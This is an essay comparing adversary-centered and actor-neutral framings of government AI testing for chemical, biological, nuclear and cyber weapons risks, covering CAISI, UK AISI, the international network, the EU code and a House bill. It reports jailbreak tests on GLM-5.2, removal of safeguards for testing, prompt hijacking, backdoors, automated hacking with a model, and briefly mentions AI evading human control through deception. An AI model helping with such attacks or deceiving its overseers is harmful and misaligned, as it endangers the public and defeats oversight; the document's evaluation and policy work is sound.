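# Adversary-Centered and Actor-Neutral Framings of Government AI Testing for Weapons Risks

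## How governments test AI models for weapons risks, and where an actor enters the test

Several governments now test whether AI models could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Many also test for help with cyberattacks, since a model that can find and exploit software flaws can also do damage on a large scale. Public institutes founded in 2023 or later do most of the testing, and they concentrate on frontier models, the most capable at a given time.

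Officials and researchers describe the weapons risks of AI models in two ways. In an adversary-centered framing, the risk is what a named rival state could gain or do through its own models or weapons programs. In an actor-neutral framing, the risk is what a model enables, regardless of which country made it or who might use it. The choice of framing affects which models an institute tests, what it compares them with and how it interprets the scores.

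The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST dates the renaming to June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026). It issued its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 under the name CAISI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also began in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links such institutes. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety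 Institutes and took its present name in December 2025.

The institutes' published lists of weapons are shorter than the CBRN label suggests. NIST's page on the center's tasks, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud. Neither mentions nuclear weapons. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so some of the work probably happens out of public view.

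### From access to a score

An institute needs access to a model to test it, and how it gets that access depends on how the developer released the model. A closed model runs only on its developer's service or a licensed host, so an institute needs the developer's cooperation to get more access than an ordinary customer. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. A developer can also decline to submit a model. Anthropic first held a new model back from UK AISI in September 2026, when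 it released Claude Mythos 5.1, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model (the numerical parameters that training produces), so an institute needs no permission to test it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Beijing company, CAISI downloaded the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI did not query Z.ai's service and cautions that results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards.

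Next the institute chooses tasks. It cannot safely test a model by having it help with a real mass-casualty attack. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI published before its name change, describes working backward from the harm. Staff map a path by which someone could cause it, pick out the steps where a model might remove an obstacle, and write harmless stand-in tasks for those steps. A stand-in is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real step, which domain experts have to confirm.

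The same mapping produces thresholds, which are levels of capability or uplift at which a government or developer has said it would act, for instance by requiring stronger protections before release. UK AISI wanted to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold, though at the time it described this as a longer-term ambition.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. They make it harder to measure the most a model can do, because a refusal and a failure can get the same score. NIST reports that developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Sometimes only some of the safeguards are removed. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran its capability tests on American models with system-level safeguards (the filters and classifiers around a model) off and model-level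 safeguards (the refusals trained into the model) on. GLM-5.2 ran from downloaded weights and had no surrounding filters to switch off.

Even a model that doesn't refuse a task may not show its full ability without help. Researchers use the term elicitation for drawing out that ability, through better prompts, extra training on the subject, and software that lets the model use tools or try again. Even small details can affect scores: GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics benchmarks when CAISI left out an answer format supplied by Z.ai. UK AISI conceded that its own methods were still far from getting as much out of a model as a well-motivated user might. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because the testers may have failed to elicit an ability the model has.

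Some tasks are easy to score. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common cyber test, the model either finds the text hidden in the target computer or doesn't. Open-ended answers need a rubric, which experts write and a second AI model applies. For written laboratory protocols, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses a scale of up to 10, on which a protocol scoring below 5 lacks at least one essential component. The institute checked the scale by testing selected protocols in a laboratory.

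CAISI also combines many benchmarks into one number, using item response theory, a method from the testing of students. Each model gets a capability level θ and each task a difficulty level δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results at once; for its chart of overall capability it used 35 models and 15 benchmarks. On that chart a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task.

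Evaluators need a baseline to interpret a model's score. Specialists, most of them with doctorates, average 38% on UK AISI's biology questions, and by 2025 the best models had exceeded that average by about 60%. The baseline can also be the performance of a novice, a person with a search engine, or another model.

### Capability, resistance to misuse, and uplift

People often run together three measurements that can give quite different answers about the same model.

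A capability test measures what the model can do when as little as possible holds it back. ExploitBench, one of CAISI's cyber tests, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a flawed version of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. In the July 2026 evaluation, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%.

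A test of resistance to misuse measures how hard it is to get a model to help when it has the same safeguards as the public version. CAISI gave 30 plainly malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals). The model refused most of them. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose.

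GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. But CAISI graded compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a model could look dangerous on this test by giving confident but wrong answers. Anyone who has an open-weight model's weights can also remove its refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be.

Uplift is how much access to a model increases a person's or group's chance of completing a harmful task. Measuring it requires human participants. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as measuring how access to AI affects human performance, through randomized trials or similar methods. The comparison group normally keeps its existing tools, including internet search, as in UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. In one such study, UK AISI found that the odds of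 writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing live virus, were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using frontier models as for those with only the internet.

None of the three can substitute for the others. A model with extensive chemistry knowledge may give little uplift, because the user could have found the same material in a textbook or lacks the practical skill to use it. A very capable model with strong safeguards may give no help to an ordinary user but a great deal to someone who gets past the safeguards.

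Even some people who build the tests confuse capability with uplift. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, consists of 600 questions with ambiguous, possibly harmful uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the aim was to learn how much uplift a novice could get. Scale ran about 30 models and reported that they were right about half the time, that the best reached roughly 67%, and that models usually answered even when they had recognized a question as dual-use. These results measure capability and refusals. They are relevant to uplift, but to measure it Scale would have to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't.

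NIST has drafted separate guidance for automated benchmarks and uplift studies: *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (open for comment until March 2026) and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026, open for comment until February 2027). Automated benchmarks are much more common, partly because they take less time. In the tiered scheme that UK AISI was piloting, automated tests took a few days, and a worrying result led to one or two weeks of closer manual work. Full expert probing and uplift studies came last and could take several weeks.

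### Three places for an actor

An actor can enter any of these tests as the developer of the model, as the feared user, or as the comparison.

The most visible actor is the model's developer. One item on CAISI's task list covers cyber, biological and chemical risks without naming an actor, and another covers the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems. The GLM-5.2 evaluation fits the second item, since its opening sentence identifies Z.ai as a company based in the People's Republic of China (PRC). UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is neutral about developers. It pools results from tests of more than 30 systems, and the institute says it does not intend to compare particular models or developers.

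Every test of misuse also assumes a certain kind of user. DualChem assumes a novice. UK AISI recommends that when the concern is an inexperienced person, the prompts should reflect that inexperience, perhaps by being taken directly from recorded sessions with such people. If the concern is someone skilled and well funded, it recommends that testers put more specialized effort into elicitation. Neither of these users is given a nationality. An adversary-centered test would assume that the user is a particular state weapons program, meaning a government effort with its own experts, money and facilities.

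An actor can also enter the test through the choice of comparison, which is less conspicuous and can shape the result before anyone runs a test. When CAISI charts progress over time, it counts a model as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country, and it fits separate trend lines for the United States and China, so nationality is part of the statistic. By contrast, UK AISI tested the same GLM-5.2, along with DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and reported that these "open models" performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

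An evaluation can be adversary-centered in one of these places and neutral in another, as three of the examples show when set side by side:

| Evaluation | Developer | Feared user | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Named as PRC-based | Anyone who sends a harmful request | US models against PRC models |
| UK AISI on open-weight models and cyber | Models grouped as open-weight | No particular user | Closed frontier models |
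| UK AISI on viral recovery protocols | Frontier models, unnamed | A non-expert | Non-experts with the internet alone |

The first row is the mixed case. CAISI's safeguard tests compare a Chinese model with American ones, but the person asking the questions could be anyone, including an American at home. That person needs the model to answer, and to answer correctly, and its origin hardly matters. If the user of concern were instead the Chinese state, the refusal rate would be very little use as evidence, because a government with the weights and competent engineers could remove the refusals.

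## The case for testing with adversaries in view

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI and gave the renamed center six tasks. Congress has not passed a law establishing the center, so the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is the closest thing it has to a charter. Some of the tasks name an actor and some don't:

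| Task | Actor named |
|---|---|
| Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | None |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | None |
| Assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition | Adversaries and foreign developers |
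| Assess security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence from the use of adversaries' systems, including backdoors | Adversaries |
| Work with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluations | None |
| Represent US interests abroad against burdensome regulation, and ensure US dominance of international AI standards | Foreign governments, as regulators |

Only the second task mentions weapons, and it names no actor. The two tasks that name adversaries cover how capable rival models are, who is adopting them, and whether they spread foreign influence or contain backdoors (hidden behavior that someone who knows the trigger can activate). The last task covers foreign governments that regulate American companies, so it probably concerns the European Union at least as much as China.

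The word "demonstrable" narrows the weapons work too, by favoring harms that a tester can show now over predicted harms. This fits Lutnick's complaint in the same statement that national security had become a pretext for censorship and regulation.

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) seven weeks later. It opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI, and its section on testing frontier models directly follows a group of export control measures. But its stated reason for the testing is actor-neutral. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed the acknowledgment that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, whoever builds them. The plan has CAISI evaluate such models together with their developers. Cybersecurity Dive described the worry as new kinds of cyberattack and help with weapons of mass destruction.

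The White House wanted a different evaluation for models from the PRC. According to *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, CAISI is to study them for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate.

In one sentence of the plan, the White House connects the two kinds of testing, reasoning that because American models lead, their risks are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. On this view, a weapons test of an American model also serves as a warning about rivals, even though it doesn't include a rival's model. Still, neither document directs CAISI to find out whether a Chinese model would help a Chinese weapons program.

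### How much of this was new

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined "dual-use foundation models" without mentioning any country. These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. The non-expert in the weapons example is much like the novice assumed in DualChem.

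Rivals were more prominent a year later, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AFP's *US unveils national security memorandum on AI* (2024) reported that officials presented it partly as a way to counter the military use of AI by adversaries such as China. But its testing instructions stayed neutral. The memorandum asked the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, covering help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and assigned nuclear and radiological testing to the Department of Energy. It also made the institute the government's primary contact for private AI developers, a role that Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024) singled out and that Lutnick later kept almost word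 for word.

In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with members from the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The institute said one purpose was to prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation, which treats adversaries as users of American models. By June 2025, CAISI's work also included testing models that adversaries had developed.

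This is the clearest change on paper, but the practice started earlier. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published by Just Security in August 2026, Daniel Remler, who formerly led AI policy at the State Department, recalls that the institute tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, months before the renaming. The results then stayed inside the government for months, which Remler blames on indecision at the top of the Commerce Department. He now campaigns for faster testing, which gives him a reason to tell the story this way, but his account is first-hand.

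The Trump administration kept the voluntary agreements, the partner agencies and most of the list of weapons, but dropped evasion of human control from the stated priorities. It expanded the work to cover rival models, their adoption by Americans and their political content, and began to use comparisons between American and rival models in public. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in the autumn of 2025, Lutnick said in a statement carried by NIST that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

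### What a state can do with a model

These documents contain instructions and very little argument. The fullest argument is in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Red Lines* distinguishes two ways in which Chinese AI could harm the United States. The CCP could use the models itself, or the models could spread abroad, where they would help other hostile actors and make foreign users dependent on China.

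Anyone who uses a model directly to develop a weapon still needs a laboratory, materials, trained staff and money, or, for a cyberattack, targets and infrastructure. A small group usually lacks most of these, while a major state has them all. Even a modest improvement in planning or software could therefore do more damage if a state used it, because it would add to an effort that is already large.

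Remler also argues that the Chinese state can count on access to the models. A 2017 law requires every organization and citizen to assist intelligence work, and the policy of military-civil fusion is meant to give the People's Liberation Army (PLA) access to commercial breakthroughs. Remler grants that friction slows this process but says that no company has the legal basis or political room to refuse. He cites procurement records, analyzed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that show the PLA increasingly adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. In those records, 70% of the entities that won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024 were nontraditional vendors that did not report state ownership. Researchers at Beihang University, a PLA partner, have filed patents for using DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions.

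The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Anthropic reported that a likely Chinese group had used its model to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. An American company can monitor its own service for such use and cut it off, but not when the attacker runs a Chinese model on local machines. As of spring 2026, Remler judged that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking could handle ordinary security tasks but needed human guidance for complex attacks with several steps. He expected Chinese models to stop needing that guidance during 2026.

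At least one Chinese model seems to have caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building exploits. In July 2026, CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. In September, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP cited that finding in a joint report in November on American companies' use of Chinese models.

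The argument is weaker for biological weapons, as Remler partly concedes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, against a human average of 22.6%, but this "may not matter for the CCP with its scientific talent". The experts who enable a state to turn knowledge into weapons also make it less dependent on a model. Remler adds that AI could in time allow more dangerous experiments, and that, according to the State Department, China has never verified the dismantling of its old offensive biological program. These are reasons to keep watching China's biological work, but they don't show that a chatbot's virology score measures the threat.

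For biology, then, the case rests mostly on other people getting access to Chinese models. The developer's nationality matters here if Chinese models tend to have weak safeguards. Remler reports that on a benchmark of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's Hunyuan models fell from 98% to 6%, and that of ByteDance's Doubao models from 96% to 7%, when the companies moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the drop. If he is right that the exposure caused the recovery, outside testing can change what Chinese companies do without their cooperation. This benefit is limited for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals.

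### Rivalry without an attack

A rival's progress in AI can matter even if nobody launches an attack, because governments decide whether to intervene in a conflict, and how hard to bargain, partly by judging what the other side could do. If AI lets the PLA process intelligence and make decisions faster, the balance in a crisis over Taiwan could shift, and the United States would lose some of its influence even if there were no war. Security in this sense is relative, so an American gain offsets part of a Chinese one. A government that tracked only catastrophic misuse would miss such shifts in the balance.

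This explains why CAISI compares countries on tasks such as mathematics and software engineering, which have little to do with mass-casualty weapons. Remler considers Chinese models good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning, but too immature for wider military use. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs, the leading Chinese systems solved about 50% of the problems, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 55%. Such a small difference is weak evidence of who could cause a disaster, but it suggests that the PLA could get useful tools from Chinese developers.

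The comparisons also help officials judge their own policies. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China to slow its AI development. Chinese companies respond partly through distillation, training their models on the outputs of better American ones. The capability of Chinese models reflects the net effect of both, so Remler treats it as a proxy for how well the controls are working. The proxy is rough because officials can't tell from a high score whether a company smuggled chips, copied outputs or developed a better method.

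### Dependence on a rival's models

The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese AI to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen argue that an AI model would be harder to remove because companies can modify it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Over seven months, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

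Dependence gives the supplier leverage. The committees point to new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. In Just Security, Remler gives the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in the summer of 2026. Under its license, a company whose business is selling access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its annual revenue exceeds $20 million.

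Remler argues that some problems stay in the weights of a Chinese open-weight model even when it runs on American hardware, while accepting that such a copy sends no data to China and that the developer can't alter it remotely or switch it off. The local copy still reproduces the CCP's positions on Taiwan and is still unusually easy to hijack with instructions hidden in the text it reads. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on topics that the CCP probably considers sensitive. This could be a side effect of political training rather than sabotage, and Remler allows for biases that no one designed.

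These are sound reasons to examine Chinese models before using them in a power grid or a bank, but they have much less to do with weapons. Flawed code in a power grid could help a hostile state attack it, but a model's account of the Tiananmen massacre has no bearing on whether it can help someone produce a virus. A single verdict on both kinds of risk can make a model with weak weapons capabilities look dangerous because of how it answers political questions.

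In September and October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House Homeland Security Committee treats the breaches as a warning of what Chinese models could bring. But the tool was useful to the attacker because it was capable and free to download, and an equally capable American open-weight model would probably have worked as well.

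### The neglected half of the field

A government also owes protection to its own citizens before anyone else, so American officials can reasonably ask first which models threaten Americans and which ones American companies are about to install. They also have reason to spend public money on testing the models whose developers disclose the least. Chinese developers publish much less than the leading American ones, which release long reports on their own tests and let CAISI examine unreleased models. Remler found no technical paper on a Chinese model that mentioned testing for biological risks, and he complains that the most rigorous Western studies of AI and biological weapons also leave out Chinese systems.

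He wrote in June 2026 that UK AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds, because UK AISI often reports pooled results without naming any model. The institute has since named Chinese models in its cyber work, and it assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. The broader complaint still has some force, because if testers examine only the models whose makers cooperate, the most open companies will look the most dangerous.

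Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and to have any classified or confidential parts ready for officials within 96 hours. He also proposes that the Department of Energy run a classified testing program for Chinese models at the national laboratories. Seventy-two hours is enough for automated benchmarks but far too short for an uplift study, so these reports would mostly cover capability and safeguards.

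In Just Security, he extends this into a sequence of testing, then standards, then restrictions. The standards would cover resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, backdoors, and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Any model that met them would count as safe, whether American or foreign, so the standards are mostly actor-neutral. The restrictions do take nationality into account, and he offers two precedents for them. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, regardless of how well they performed, because Russian law could compel the company to work with the intelligence services. In January 2025 the department restricted a category of Chinese technology for internet-connected cars. Test results would help define a restriction of the second kind by showing which models and uses it should cover. They would hardly matter for a ban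 like the one on Kaspersky, because its legal basis is who controls the company.

### From a task list to a statute

A bill in Congress would put much of this approach into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on 18 June with cosponsors from both parties. It would establish CAISI by statute as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In 2024, the committee that handled H.R. 9363 had approved a bill for a similar center, whose purpose was to keep American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The stated purpose of H.R. 9363 still includes American leadership but no longer mentions robustness, resilience, or safety.

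The revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), defines "foreign adversary" by reference to a list in defense procurement law, which consists of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the director's weapons-related duties, the center would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their systems for risks "related to cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear threats". That clause doesn't specify who might misuse the systems. Separately, the center would evaluate systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and compare their capabilities at milestones the director chooses.

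The second track leaves out most countries. A French or South Korean developer could sign a voluntary agreement. Otherwise, the center would have to rely on broader wording, such as a clause covering "any relevant" system. Yet a dangerous open-weight model from an allied country would be available to the same users as a Chinese one.

The adversary language also spread through a smaller change to the voluntary agreements. The 16 June draft of the House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* opened them to any capable developer or evaluator. The revised text, six days later, excluded those located in a foreign adversary. The center could still test a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but it could not examine a closed Chinese model under such an agreement even if a Chinese company offered, which is unlikely.

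The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, after adding work on AI agents and on AI that carries out AI research. The full House does not appear to have voted on it by early December 2026. The bill gives the center no power to regulate and authorizes $20 million a year. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In *Red Lines*, Remler asks for at least $10 to 20 million a year to evaluate Chinese models, so on his figures this work alone could use half to all of the authorized budget. By August he was asking for $60 million for the whole center. Obernolte had offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrawn it.

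### Whether a lead measures danger

The main objection to this case is that relative advantage doesn't measure catastrophic risk. The formula CAISI uses to combine benchmarks shows why. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ). Suppose the task is dangerous and an American model stays two units more capable than its Chinese rival. If the Chinese model's capability is δ − 4, it succeeds about 2% of the time and the American model about 12%. If its capability is δ + 2, the rates are about 88% and 98%. The American lead is the same in both cases, but in the second almost anyone with either model can complete the task.

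Remler himself makes a version of this objection. He argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign on its own threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better, and that rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. Lutnick reacted to the DeepSeek results by saying that American AI dominates, which is the kind of reading Remler warns against. Remler proposes to keep testing Chinese models but to measure them against fixed thresholds. A policy could then have a definite goal, such as delaying when Chinese AI can sustain certain kinds of autonomous hacking. He acknowledges that current benchmarks don't fully support this.

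Supporters of the comparison can also reply that a lead buys time. If American models reach a dangerous capability first, American companies can use them to find and repair flaws before rivals have the same capability. The joint House report says it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Its main example is a Zhipu model that matched Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, which is still a gap of nearly six months. The value of such a lead depends on how much defenders could repair in that time, and to judge that they need to know what the models can do as well as how far apart they are.

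Measuring Chinese models against thresholds answers the objection to testing them, but it weakens the reason for singling them out. A capability that is dangerous in a Chinese open-weight model is just as dangerous in an American one if the feared user is a criminal or a terrorist group. Nationality still matters if the feared user is the Chinese state, but the tests are least suited to that case, because a score on a virology exam is very weak evidence of what a government with its own scientists would gain.

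## The case for testing without naming an actor

Four months before Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its tasks, the British government renamed its institute and described its work without mentioning a rival country. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on serious AI risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

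Every item on that list is a harm. Kyle said of the models' origin, "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from." He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he credited American companies with taking security risks seriously but added that Britain had to scrutinize all models "regardless of their jurisdiction of origin". DeepSeek-R1 had come out about a month earlier, so he was probably thinking of Chinese models. If so, his reason for testing them was neutrality, which meant testing them on the same terms as American models.

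Kyle said in the UK government's announcement that the institute's work wouldn't change. It would not cover bias or freedom of speech, which his department handles elsewhere. The British remit therefore includes nothing like CAISI's study of Communist Party talking points, the part of American testing most specific to one country. The main addition was a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, which would study AI-made images of child sexual abuse as one of its first subjects. Many of the offenders presumably live in Britain, so a list of foreign adversaries would not include them.

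### What the network has agreed

The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed that May. Germany and Italy endorsed the statement but did not become members in their own right, and Kenya joined later.

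The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organizations in its mission statement of 21 November 2024. It set four priorities: research on risks and capabilities, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting the results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement doesn't name any country as a threat, but it doesn't mention weapons either, so the omission is weak evidence that the members hold a considered view of weapons risk. They had agreed to cooperate on science, which they could do without agreeing on who their adversaries were.

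The network's members dropped "safety" from its name at a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where the UK also became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* justified the new focus on measurement mainly by the need for public trust, which it called vital to AI adoption.

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement that the members published after San Diego. According to the list, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, and consider how results vary across languages and cultures. The United States also supported the list, since NIST published it as the *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science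 Publishes Consensus Areas*, a few months after CAISI publicly compared DeepSeek's models with American ones.

One question the members left open is whether evaluations should use risk models, meaning theories of how the thing measured could lead to real-world harm. Such a theory has to include someone who does the harm, or at least lets it happen, so the network has not yet agreed that a test needs an imagined user.

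The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* covers automated tests of language models and draws heavily on NIST's draft guidance. Much of it concerns elicitation. Evaluators should divide their questions into a handful for exploration, typically 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20 to 30% that they don't look at until the final run. Otherwise they may fit the prompts to the questions and overestimate the model. They should score every model by the same criteria, but they may prompt models differently to get the best performance from each. They should also record whether safeguards were on or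 off. This advice applies equally to Chinese and American models.

The members' omissions matter more for weapons testing. Their guidance does not cover human uplift studies, attacks on safeguards, expert assessment of specialized skills, or the interpretation of results. The network had made shared interpretation one of its four priorities in 2024.

None of the three joint testing exercises that the network had reported by early 2026 measured weapons uplift. The second tested models in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested AI agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led a strand, run in nine languages, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led one on cyberattacks. The United States isn't among the listed participants, although the testers used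 CAISI's version of one benchmark.

The cyber strand came closest to a weapons test. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 professional-level capture-the-flag problems from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They made ten attempts at each problem, then changed one setting at a time, such as the randomness of the output or the limit on how much text the model could process. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than any setting did. The models succeeded in roughly a tenth of attempts on Cybench and more than half on Intercode, while doubling the text limit barely helped. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode problems on some attempts but not others, so a single run would have been a poor guide to its ability.

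Seah and colleagues state that capabilities were not their main interest, and they identify the two models only as E and F. This strand of work produced useful knowledge about how to run a cyber test, but nobody could use it to decide which model was dangerous or for whom.

### Two definitions of weapons risk

The EU has gone further than the network and defined the risk. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the European market, and they can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, as CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology) explains, providers must always assess four specified risks, including CBRN. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, drafted by independent experts, defines this as the risk of enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents". A model can add to the risk by "significantly lowering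 the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", at any stage from the design of a weapon to its use.

The definition's wording about barriers to entry fits a novice, while the wording about impact also fits someone who could already build a weapon and does not exclude governments. The word "accidents" extends the definition to cases in which nobody intends harm, such as a laboratory in a friendly country losing control of a pathogen that a model helped design. An evaluator who starts from a list of enemies could easily miss that case. The wording is also the same for American, Chinese and French companies.

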